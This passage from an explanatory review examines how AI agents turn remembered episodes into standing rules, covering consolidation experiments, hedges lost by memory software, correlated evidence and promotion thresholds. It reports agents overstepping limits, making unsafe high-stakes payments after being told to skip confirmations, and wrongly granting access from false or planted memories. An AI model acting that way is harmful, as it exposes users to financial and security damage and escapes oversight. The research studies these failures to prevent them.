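Badly designed trials can also reject true rules. An early version of EvoBelief discarded a correct rule about plant nutrients because nothing had grown, although there may have been no seed in the soil. That version completed none of its six trial tasks. Wang and colleagues then changed the software so that a missing plant counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough.

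### Rules that an agent can't easily try

A trial needs a situation that the agent can repeat and an outcome that can be checked, and user preferences usually provide neither. For example, an agent that sends a short and a long version of every email will annoy the user long before it has enough data, and no program can check whether the user liked how short an email was. FGSE excludes such cases because it drops every task that its verifier can't score.

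Some other rules are just as hard to try. An agent should not test "never delete the production database" by deleting it. A rule about annual tax returns can be tried in normal use only once a year, and the benefits of a naming convention may take months to appear. Wang and colleagues suggest that costly or irreversible experiments should run under explicit risk limits or with human approval. Where outcomes are partly random, they recommend statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

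An agent can often test a preference for harm even when it can't measure the benefit. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents then faced simulated tasks with higher stakes, including a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The agents' notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between 66% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.7. Only the user can say whether fewer questions are welcome during a clean-up, but a simulation can show that the note is too broad before the agent handles a real payment.

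## The case for keeping episodes and writing few rules

The checks described so far begin after a language model has drafted a rule, but some researchers think the drafting itself causes most of the damage. The model has to decide which episodes belong together and which details to drop, and it can get both wrong even when every episode is accurate. On this view, an agent should keep its episodes, consult them directly and rarely turn them into rules. Ding and colleagues describe the raw record of events as the foundation from which other kinds of memory derive. Keeping that record lets an agent rewrite a bad rule using details that can't be recovered from the rule itself.

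### Consolidating once and consolidating repeatedly

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this view in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using puzzles modelled on the ARC-AGI benchmark. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid of each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The puzzles came from six families. In one, the solver picks out the largest object, and in another, every object of a certain colour.

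The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. In the one-pass version, the model wrote its memory from all the solutions at once. In the streaming version, it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times. The model then retried the same puzzles with access to the memory, and solved 18 with the one-pass memory but only 10 with the streamed one.

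The model still solved 10 out of 19, or 53%, and failed on the other 47%. Zhang and colleagues report a failure rate of 54% in their abstract and 46% in their introduction. The introduction is about right, and 54% is roughly the share the model solved.

The single run also exaggerated the difference. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass consolidation and 55.8% with streaming, a gap of 14 points rather than 42. The 100% starting point is misleading too, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model happened to solve. On a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, it succeeded in only 58.5% of attempts. With a consolidated memory, its success rate dropped slightly to 55.1% after one round, then to 38.5% after ten.

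To find out which part of the update was responsible, the researchers gave 400 solved puzzles to GPT-5.4, one at a time, and tested it on 50 new ones from the same families. They varied what the model could do to its stored rules at each update.

| Memory | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Rules that the model may rewrite | 43.2% |
| Rules that it may only add to | 50.0% |
| Rules that it may add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
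| Rules that it adds without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The solved puzzles themselves, with no rules | 76.6% |

Whether rewriting is the most damaging step, as Zhang and colleagues say, depends on how often the model updates its memory. With one puzzle per update, banning rewriting added only 7 points, about the same as the variation between runs, while hiding the earlier rules added another 20. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the rules didn't help, and duplicates piled up until they overflowed the model's input. Allowing deletion but not rewriting worked well in both cases.

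The solved puzzles may work better than rules partly because they contain program code that the solver can adapt. When the researchers stored the solutions in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as with the best set of rules.

### Agents that manage their own memory

A capable agent might avoid these problems if it could decide what to write. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their memory in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let each reason for as long as its settings allowed.

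| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. Each best score is the highest of several noisy measurements on 50 puzzles, so some later decline is likely by chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the two drops of 22 points. The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, and each fell from its peak in at least one setting, where some decline is again likely by chance.

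In another experiment, agents could choose at each step whether to keep an episode, delete an entry or consolidate. They filled their episode store and wrote few rules. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that these agents were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time, but the paper's ten-run averages don't show a doubling. After 400 puzzles, the agents with a choice scored 49.0% and those that had to consolidate scored 43.2% when puzzles arrived one at a time. With eight or 32 puzzles per update, the agents that had to consolidate scored higher.

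The evidence for writing no rules at all is stronger. It comes from a control in which the agent reads logs of past attempts before each new task. A language model has summarised each attempt separately. On ALFWorld's household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 51.6% of the time without memory and 91.1% with all the logs. Three systems that turn the same attempts into lessons scored between 57.1% and 75.3%. Results on AppWorld's everyday-app tasks were mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 68% without memory, 66% with all the logs and 74% with ACE, one of the lesson-writing systems.

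### Wrong groups, lost conditions and near-duplicates

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which consolidation produces bad rules. One is grouping episodes that don't belong together. After ten passes over the 19 puzzles, the memory in one run had shrunk to a single rule for all six families: treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a new puzzle that only required deleting every object of one colour. It got all ten test grids right without memory, but when given the rule it looked for a frame and got none right.

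Models can learn to separate the families, but slowly. An agent that was free to choose what to keep needed 568 examples before its store covered all six families. An agent that has to write a rule after every session starts writing rules before it has seen that many examples.

Consolidation can also remove the conditions under which a rule applies. One rule began with a note that some puzzles also require mirroring the objects inside the frame. Later rewrites replaced the mirroring with recolouring, and then the recolouring with a shift in position. Similarly, "clear the cache after updating a library" can become "always clear the cache first".

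In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a rule with a missing condition, which they found while testing IBM's memory software on AppWorld. Several episodes had led to the rule that, when reading a long list, the agent should keep requesting pages until one contains fewer items than the page limit. This works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed 20, but the service returned 5 items at a time, so the agent mistook the first page for the last and missed the rest. The researchers fixed the rule by hand, telling the agent to set a limit explicitly and continue until a page comes back empty. Counting repetitions wouldn't have exposed the fault, because several episodes already supported the rule.

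The third problem is overfitting to near-duplicates. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly supplied puzzles from one family, the memory kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A coding agent that sees the same test fail forty times in a week may likewise learn a lot about that test without learning anything about the cache. Repeated rewriting can also make a rule too vague to use. After GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes on a single puzzle 50 times, a reference to the largest size had become "a derived per-object numeric attribute".

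A model can turn its own mistakes into rules. In a run that included failed attempts, two of the five final rules described an operation that none of the puzzles required. The model had inferred it from a recurring fragment of its faulty code.

### How hearsay becomes fact

Consolidation can also remove words that show how sure somebody was. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied the consequences with an agent that controls access to resources. A fictional employee, Alice, has the lowest of four clearance levels, but the agent's memory describes her as an administrator. The agent can grant, deny or escalate each of her requests. Kwon worded the false claim in seven ways and put each version directly into the prompts of five models. The table shows how often they wrongly granted access.

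| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
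| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mix of requests sets the 81% ceiling. The models responded mainly to how confident the claim sounded and mostly ignored its stated source. But some hedges failed, such as "reportedly", which four of the five models treated exactly like a flat statement. Most of these models are old, and when Kwon tested GPT-5.4 separately, it discounted nearly all hearsay.

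Kwon then tested whether memory software removes hedges. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, turned casual remarks into statements of fact every time. For example, a remark that Alice "made admin last Friday" became "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". But none of the remarks contained a hedge such as "probably", so the test is better evidence that the software drops tone and the speaker's identity than that it drops doubt.

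A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used claims with real hedges. Zep never turned "probably" into a flat fact, but it recorded "rumor has it" claims as flat facts for 11 of 12 fictional people, while also keeping the original remark. Better instructions can prevent much of the harm from lost hedges. When Kwon told the model that extracts facts to preserve any hedge, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were originally confident.

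Storing the casual remarks word for word made only Claude Sonnet 4.6 more cautious. The other four models granted access as often as before, which is understandable because the remarks were worded confidently. Exact wording preserves doubt only if the speaker expressed some, and it helps only if that doubt affects the model's decision.

An agent can form a confident false memory even without an attacker. In some of Kwon's sessions, Alice really had been promoted but then lost the role in a conversation the agent never saw. Both mem0 and LangMem kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

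### What it costs to keep everything

Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping every episode can't work long term, because the history grows without limit. In their experiments, consolidation also helped at first and hurt later. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent with distilled lessons succeeded 64% of the time after learning from 8 examples, up from 20% without memory. Its success rate fell back to 20% after 128 examples.

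Episodes from real work can also be very long. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of earlier bug fixes that averaged about 105,000 tokens (word fragments). Even when given the record most closely related to each task, the agent solved 24 of 99 tasks, compared with 23 without memory, and the cost per task rose by 70%. The agents referred to only about a quarter of the file and function names in these records.

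Chen and colleagues did better with a document of about 270 tokens that summarises how one earlier run located, understood, fixed and checked a bug. An agent given these documents, and a brief look at the old edits when it got stuck, solved 27.6% of tasks on average, compared with 24.9% without memory, at 17% lower cost. The improvement in solved tasks was small enough to be chance. But the documents were clearly easier to search than the full records. A search over the documents found the related run for 69% of tasks, while agents browsing the full records found it for 22%. Memory of either kind may not suit the strongest models. In single runs, the summaries lowered Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate from 47.5% to 39.4%.

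Full logs probably worked so well on ALFWorld because the tasks there are short and similar. Bug fixes are longer and more varied, and the agent has to find the useful part of each record.

Near-duplicates make searching harder still. Jayaram and colleagues found that when five tasks teach the same lesson, the five copies crowd other advice out of the search results. Their software therefore merges lessons, but only when following one amounts to following the other. This reduced 290 lessons to 191, 144 of which each came from a single original lesson. With all 191, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of AppWorld tasks, up from 79.8% without memory. With a summary of twelve rules, it completed 82.7%. These results count against writing few rules, at least for a model strong enough to use many. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with about 29 selected rules than with all 199 of its own.

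Lessons can also do harm by piling up. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a long series of coding tasks with two memory systems that keep adding lessons. Both helped at first but eventually left the agent doing worse than it did with no memory. The researchers' own system compares several attempts at each task, then adds and deletes lessons and states when each one applies. After 400 tasks it held 83 lessons, compared with 270 and 665 for the other two, and the agent using it still performed well above the agent without memory.

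Song and colleagues tested their system on WebArena's browsing tasks, varying only how it updates its memory. It succeeded on 72.9% of tasks when it added and deleted entries, 70.1% when it only added them, and 54.6% when it repeatedly rewrote them, compared with 64.2% without memory. Like the puzzle results, this is evidence against rewriting but not against rules themselves.

### Rules that keep their episodes

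An agent can write a rule and still keep the evidence behind it. Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace system links each lesson to a short explanation of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that run. The prompt tells the agent to follow the link when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

With these links, the agent averaged 90.2% across eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0% for an agent that had the same lessons without links. It failed on 4.5% of the tasks it normally solved without memory, compared with 6.5% for the agent without links, and cost 17% more to run. The links may not explain the whole difference, since the agent also did better in runs where it never opened one. Perhaps the prompt made it more selective about which lessons to follow.

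A link from a lesson to the run behind it can expose a wrong lesson, though it doesn't prove that a lesson is right. In one of the household tasks, the agent had a rule from another system that the task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp. The run behind the rule contradicted it, but the agent had no access to that run and failed a task that it could solve without memory.

Episodes linked to the cache rule would preserve the error messages, the library versions and the runs that passed. The agent could then notice that every failure followed a library update and narrow the rule. It could also recalculate a likelihood ratio if its estimate of the baseline rate changed. If the rule came from a user's remark, the agent could check whether the user had said "always" or "maybe try".

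Links also make it possible to repair the effects of a bad memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes software that traces which later steps a faulty memory may have influenced, sets aside those with independent support, and reruns the affected ones that matter to the answer. The software can't undo effects outside the agent's records, such as an email already sent.

Software has to preserve this information each time it merges memories. An early version of Jayaram and colleagues' system silently dropped the count of supporting lessons when it combined them. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the model is instructed to keep conditions and both sides of any conflict. The merged text replaces the originals only if it keeps at least 45% of their content words and at least 60% of the votes from a panel of model judges are that nothing is missing.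 A merged rule could still pass the word check after losing a crucial exception.

Once an agent follows "always clear the cache first" as a standing rule, it no longer does runs with an uncleared cache, so the old episodes are its only record of them.

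## Are repeated observations independent evidence?

Most of the counts and tests described so far treat each new observation as a fresh piece of evidence. In the running example, a failed test is four times as probable if the uncleared cache is to blame, so three independent failures multiply the odds in favour of the rule by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Now suppose a machine breaks down, one test run fails on it, and three sessions each record that failure. Once the run has failed, the second and third reports add nothing, so all three together multiply the odds by only 4. (An agent that knew about the breakdown would learn nothing about the cache at all.)

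If one suspicion in ten is real, three independent failures raise the probability that this one is real to 88%, while three reports of a single failure raise it to 31%. The likelihood ratio is 64 in the first case and 4 in the second, and the limit for promotion in Wald's test was 18. Whether the agent should promote the rule therefore depends on whether the three reports describe independent failures or the same one.

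Dependence also breaks the guarantees of the statistical tests. Suppose each session has five runs, and the 10% baseline comes entirely from a test server that is down in one session out of ten, making every run in that session fail. If runs were independent, an agent that requires five failures in twenty would promote a rule about a harmless cache 4.3% of the time. Here one bad session produces five failures, so the agent promotes the rule if any of the four sessions is bad, which happens 34% of the time. The betting test is supposed to limit false promotion to 5% however long it runs, but here it promotes the rule within two sessions 19% of the time. Treating each session as one observation restores the limit, though the agent then needs five runs to get one observation.

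### Effective sample size

Many observations are neither copies nor fully independent. Statisticians describe such cases by the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. If n observations each have variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent observations has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

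effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten observations with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5 ≈ 1.8 independent ones. More observations barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*Split the Labor* (2026) proposes that the software discount evidence by grouping observations that share an origin and multiplying each group's total score by 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the size of the group. For three failures with ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is one half. Halving the score reduces the likelihood ratio from 64 to 8, which is too low for promotion. The discount is correct for independent observations and for exact copies, but generally only approximate for cases in between.

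*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives an exact answer for one simple case, in which each source issues three reports on a yes-or-no question and every report is correct 65% of the time. If the correlation between reports from the same source is 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth 1.70 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 1.27. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, so it slightly overstates the evidence.

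An agent rarely knows ρ. For repeated attempts at the same task, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring the intraclass correlation in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If it is high, a retry mostly repeats what the first attempt showed. Their estimates took 8 to 16 trials to stabilize for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, so an agent that has seen a pattern only three times will have to guess ρ.

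### How agents repeat themselves

Retries are the most obvious source of dependence, but agents also copy each other's notes. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents with a shared memory. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 proposed an average of 8.3 claims per run when they could read that memory and 2.2 when they couldn't. With access, they named an existing memory as a source for 189 of about 500 claims. Removing access cut the total by roughly twice that number. Every claim went into the memory here, including 28 false ones with access and 27 without, so the copying added agreement without adding new falsehoods. A policy that counts supporters could mistake that agreement for evidence, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

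Agents can also agree because they received the same instructions or relied on the same tool. Qi and colleagues took 83 candidate memories from real agent logs and sorted them by how the observations supporting each one were related.

| Relation between observations | Candidates | Share that human labellers did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46 | 15% |
| Shared tool | 8 | 50% |
| One agent repeating itself | 7 | 71% |
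| Shared prompt | 4 | 100% |
| Copied source | 3 | 100% |
| Low-trust source | 8 | 100% |
| Unknown | 7 | 100% |

The differences are large, but the groups are small. The labelling instructions also made some of the difference inevitable, because labellers could approve a candidate only if its support was independent or someone had explicitly verified it.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 configurations of models and prompts and estimated that they were worth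 about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new model added more than a new prompt.

Stronger models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The original panel of three was still more accurate, at 93.3%, so the panel with the most independent evidence isn't always the most accurate.

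The same problem affects Lin and colleagues' market experiment, where two matching proposals from one model were enough for promotion.

### Beliefs that produce their own support

A stored belief can also affect what the agent observes next, as in Du's example of the agent that stops calling an outside service. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores rival explanations for a timeout, such as a permanent failure and a temporary limit on requests, and gives each a probability. The agent therefore still has a reason to try again.

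However, the system's update formula doesn't distinguish independent observations from copies. If an explanation has probability p and a new observation supports it with strength Δ, the new probability is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ). If p and Δ are both 0.5, three new observations raise the probability to 0.94, even if all three describe the same timeout.

An agent can also misread its own failures. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a task whose rules forbid paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. After the payment fails, the agent decides it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. It could easily draw the same conclusion from the next rejection.

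*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes error reproduction, in which a rule shapes what an agent does, the agent stores a record of what it did, and a model later infers the same rule from that record. After a month of following "always clear the cache first", the coding agent has hundreds of records in which it cleared the cache and the tests passed. If a user decides the rule is bad and deletes it, the next consolidation may well write it again. EvoBelief guards against this by not counting successes that came from following a rule as new support for it.

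Wang and colleagues propose storing only the records and their outcomes. Their agent writes guidance for each task when it needs some, then discards it. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. This is weak evidence about error reproduction, because the agent also learns which kind of guidance to write, and that could explain its success. The paper's direct evidence for error reproduction is an association between earlier rules and later ones.

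Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied where such a loop leads. A model repeatedly answered questions using records from a store and added each answer to the same store, which never deleted anything. When 90% of the initial records were false, most runs ended with either few false records or almost only false ones. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended between about 31% and 51% false, compared with the 20% expected if the results were spread evenly. Which way a run went depended on how readily the model copied false records it had just read. Because the researchers planted the false records, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

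A check that admitted only self-consistent answers made the problem worse. It left every model's store 99.3% false, because it favoured the answer already in most of the records.

The runs in these experiments were not fully independent either. Five models tested with the same random seed tended to have similar outcomes, so their five runs carried only as much information as 1.33 independent ones. With three seeds, a model's early copying rate appeared to predict almost perfectly how often its memory store filled with falsehoods (a rank correlation of 0.98), but with 44 seeds, estimates of that correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.80.

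An outside check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models graded an agent's past answers more accurately but still tended to overrate the same wrong ones. They then used a correction that was meant to make different errors and didn't require knowing the correct answers. With it, an agent got 56.9% of database queries right, compared with 54.0% when it trusted its own grades and 52.4% with no memory.

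### GovMem

Qi and colleagues built a system called GovMem to keep correlated observations from turning into rules. It audits proposed memories separately from the agent that does the work. First it gathers similar observations into a candidate and records where each one came from. It then groups the observations by dependence, so that those with the same prompt, tool, intermediate context or original event don't count as separate evidence. It also looks for counterevidence and checks whether the observations apply where the agent would use the rule. Finally, it promotes the candidate to a rule, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

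The first test of GovMem used synthetic candidates, which included copied truths, copied falsehoods, outdated claims and claims that held only elsewhere. When recurrence alone decided promotion, 59.7% of the promoted claims were false (reported as "false promotion"). Counting distinct sources did no better, with 62.5% false, and missed half of the good candidates. With GovMem, 4.0% of the promoted claims were false. It promoted 96% of the good candidates and sent 15% of all candidates to review. The test suited GovMem because the synthetic data contained the signals it was designed to use.

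The 120 real candidates described earlier were a harder test. They came from 79 recorded agent runs and from reports on the researchers' own project. Human labellers approved 67 of the candidates.

| Policy | Promoted | Not approved | False share | Good candidates promoted | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote whatever recurs | 120 | 53 | 44.2% | 100% | 0 |
| Count distinct sources | 110 | 44 | 40.0% | 98.5% | 0 |
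| Count sources and check scope | 105 | 39 | 37.1% | 98.5% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 9.7% | 97.0% | 45 |
| Review everything correlated | 61 | 2 | 3.3% | 88.1% | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 3.2% | 44.8% | 83 |

GovMem promoted only one unapproved candidate, but it sent 69% of all candidates to a person. A much simpler policy was nearly as safe. It sends every candidate with correlated evidence to review and applies the ordinary source and scope checks to the rest. It promoted one more bad candidate than GovMem and 29 more good ones, and it needed 24 fewer reviews. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem doesn't outperform it. From the 35 candidates they had set aside during development, GovMem promoted nine, and one of those was bad, though nine is too few to conclude much.

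GovMem did worse on material from outside the project. The researchers extracted 361 candidates from public runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and two people reviewed 133 of them. An earlier version of the dependence policy had promoted 72 of these, 11 had passed a stricter verification check, and 50 were borderline. None of the 133 was safe to promote. The final verdict was to reject 114 and leave 19 for further review.

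The rejects included all 11 candidates that had passed verification. The supposed proof was usually standard output from a testing tool, a warning, a list of files or the agent's own commentary. The researchers had chosen many of the 133 because they already looked suspicious, so the result doesn't mean that agents never produce a safe rule. It does show that grouping observations by dependence can't help when they aren't evidence for the claim.

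The two reviewers gave the same verdict on only 78 of the 133 candidates, or 59%. Given how often each reviewer used each verdict, chance would have produced about 48% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.208. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or review it further. The reviewers never both approved the same candidate.

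Li and colleagues later tested the simple review policy in their teams of agents, where software had to work out which claims were copies. The policy blocked every word-for-word copy of a false claim but missed most reworded ones. When copies were reworded, an agent that relied on the shared memory repeated the false claim in 72% of runs. Across four models, the policy admitted 12% to 33% of false claims and only 5% to 13% of true ones. The experiment had no human reviewer, so the true claims that the policy set aside never entered the memory. Another policy, which was given the true origin of every source, blocked all the copies, including the reworded ones. But it still admitted a false claim in 95% of runs when a second source had independently made the same mistake.

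### Counting evidence roots

Software can't reliably detect copying by comparing reports, as Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves. (In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many.) Suppose two reports are each correct 70% of the time, they agree, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the shared answer is correct with probability 70%. If they are independent, the probability is

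0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

The reports look the same in both cases. Any method that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both, so in at least one case it will be wrong by 7.2 percentage points or more.

Bara argues that an agent should therefore keep track of evidence roots, the original sources or events that reports come from. Summaries of one document can't together contain more information about a question than the document itself. A second summary can still be useful because it may include something the first missed.

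In Bara's model, a document's own error has variance σ², and each reading adds an independent error with variance ν². The average of m readings then has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/m.

More readings reduce the independent error (variance ν²) but not the error the readings share (variance σ²). The correlation between readings is ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²), and the effective-sample-size formula is exact for this model.

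Bara simulated the case in which the two variances are equal, so ρ is 0.5 and 32 reports from one root carry as much information as 1.9 independent ones. A method that treated the reports as independent calculated ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. They did so with one report, but with 32 they contained it only 38.1% of the time. A method that accounted for the shared root stayed at about 95%.

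An experiment with a real model gave similar results. In more than 20,000 calls, a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. When the method assumed independence, its range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one reading of a memo, but only 26.3% with 32 readings of the same memo. Allowing for the shared memo kept the figure between 85% and 94%. The remaining shortfall was mainly because the model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time (its reading errors had a correlation of 0.72). Correcting for this as well brought the figure back to 94% or 95%. By these estimates, 32 readings of one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports. Assuming independence did no harm when 16 reports came from 16 different memos.

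Bara also tried software that estimates the number of sources from how similar the reports' explanations are. Varying the explanations' wording raised the estimate by 1.4 sources on average, while raising the true number from one to four changed it by only 0.04. Bara had deliberately made the wording misleading, and the study used one model and one kind of task, so other systems may do better.

### Unknown origins and the cost of review

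If reports don't show where they came from, the agent's software has to record their origins as events happen. For each observation, it could store the session, the machine, the tool output and the memories the agent had just read. That would be enough to recognise three reports of one broken machine. But Bara points out that two sources with no recorded connection can still share an unrecorded cause, and that some participants may lie about where a claim came from. A record of origins also doesn't show how large ρ is.

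When ρ is unknown, the cautious choice is to count each root once, but this can discard real evidence. Three failures on the same machine in different weeks, with different versions of the code, are probably worth more than one observation. Shao and colleagues tested this rule by telling models to use only the first report from each source. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. When the reports were independent, the instruction moved their answers about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 had counted three exact copies as 2.9 independent reports, and the instruction improved its answers for copies like these.

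A strong model may therefore do better with a description of where each report came from than with a fixed rule. But Shao and colleagues told the models exactly how dependent the reports were on each other, which a working agent wouldn't know.

The remaining option is to ask a person, which takes a lot of time. Even the simple policy in Qi and colleagues' study sent 59 candidates to review from 79 agent runs and some project reports, or about three reviews for every four runs. At that rate, a developer who starts dozens of sessions a day would lose much of the time that the memory was supposed to save. The low agreement between the two reviewers also suggests that one person's quick verdict isn't very reliable. Using GPT-5.5 as the judge reduced reviews to 45 but let seven bad candidates through.

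User review makes most sense for preferences. A user can say in seconds whether dates should always be in DD/MM/YYYY, and nobody else knows better. But the user may know no more than the agent about the cache rule. The agent would learn more from a paired test on another machine, with and without a cleared cache.

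## How high should the threshold be?

Even when its observations are fully independent, an agent has to decide how much evidence is enough. In the running example, Wald's test required a likelihood ratio of 18 because the error targets were 5% and 10%, but those targets were only conventional. The right threshold depends on how often the agent's suspicions are correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

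### Weighing the two errors

Let π be the probability, before the agent looks at the evidence, that a candidate rule is real, and let Λ be the likelihood ratio of the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = Λ × π/(1 − π).

Let F be the cost of a false promotion and M the cost of a missed one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the rule is real with posterior probability p, promoting it costs (1 − p)F on average, and leaving it costs pM. Promotion is therefore cheaper when

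p/(1 − p) > F/M,

or, in terms of the evidence, when

Λ > (F/M) × (1 − π)/π.

The lecture notes *Detection and Estimation Theory* give the same threshold for any choice between two fully specified hypotheses.

Suppose that 2% of candidate rules are real and that a false rule does five times as much harm as a missed one. The odds against a candidate are then 49 to 1, so the likelihood ratio must reach 5 × 49 = 245. Three straight failures with an uncleared cache give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so the agent needs four. If some runs pass, it needs five failures in the first eight runs or six in the first twelve.

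Adopting a false cache rule could plausibly waste five times as much time as missing a real one. Suppose clearing the cache takes two minutes and investigating a failure takes twenty. If the cache is harmless, the rule wastes two minutes per run. If the cache causes failures, working without the rule adds an average of six minutes of investigation per run but saves the two minutes of clearing, for a net loss of four. Missing a real rule is therefore worse per run. But an agent that keeps seeing runs without clearing might correct that mistake after 50 runs, for a total loss of 200 minutes. A false rule prevents the runs that would provide evidence against it, so it might last for 500 runs and waste 1,000 minutes.

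A rough estimate of the harm from each kind of mistake is enough. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by four, so doubling the ratio of the harms raises the requirement by only half a failure. The formula also applies only when the agent has to decide now. If waiting for another run would do little harm, the agent should sometimes wait even after the likelihood ratio passes 245.

If the inputs are right, a rule promoted at this threshold has posterior odds of at least five to one, so on average no more than one promoted rule in six is false. An agent that promotes rules at a threshold of 18 when only 2% of its suspicions are real is acting as if missing a real rule were nearly three times as bad as promoting a false one.

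### A thousand candidates

An agent that searches its logs for anything that tends to precede a failure could easily produce 1,000 candidates. If 2% are real, there are 20 real patterns and 980 coincidences. A test with a 5% false-promotion probability and 90% power (the chance of promoting a real pattern) would promote 18 of the real patterns and 49 of the coincidences. So 73% of the 67 new rules would be false, even though the test met its targets for false promotions and power.

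When more of the suspicions being tested are true, a much smaller share of those that pass the same test are false, so the source of a suspicion matters. An error message that names an outdated cache file is a much better reason to suspect the cache than a correlation found by searching the logs.

The agent could lower the false-promotion probability to 0.1%, which would leave about one false rule among 19. Wald's limit would then rise from 18 to 900, but the average test on a real pattern would grow only from about 8 runs to 19, by the approximation that ignores overshoot. A coding agent that runs tests all day can easily collect the extra observations, but collecting them is a large burden if each one is a correction from an annoyed user.

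### Error limits for an endless stream

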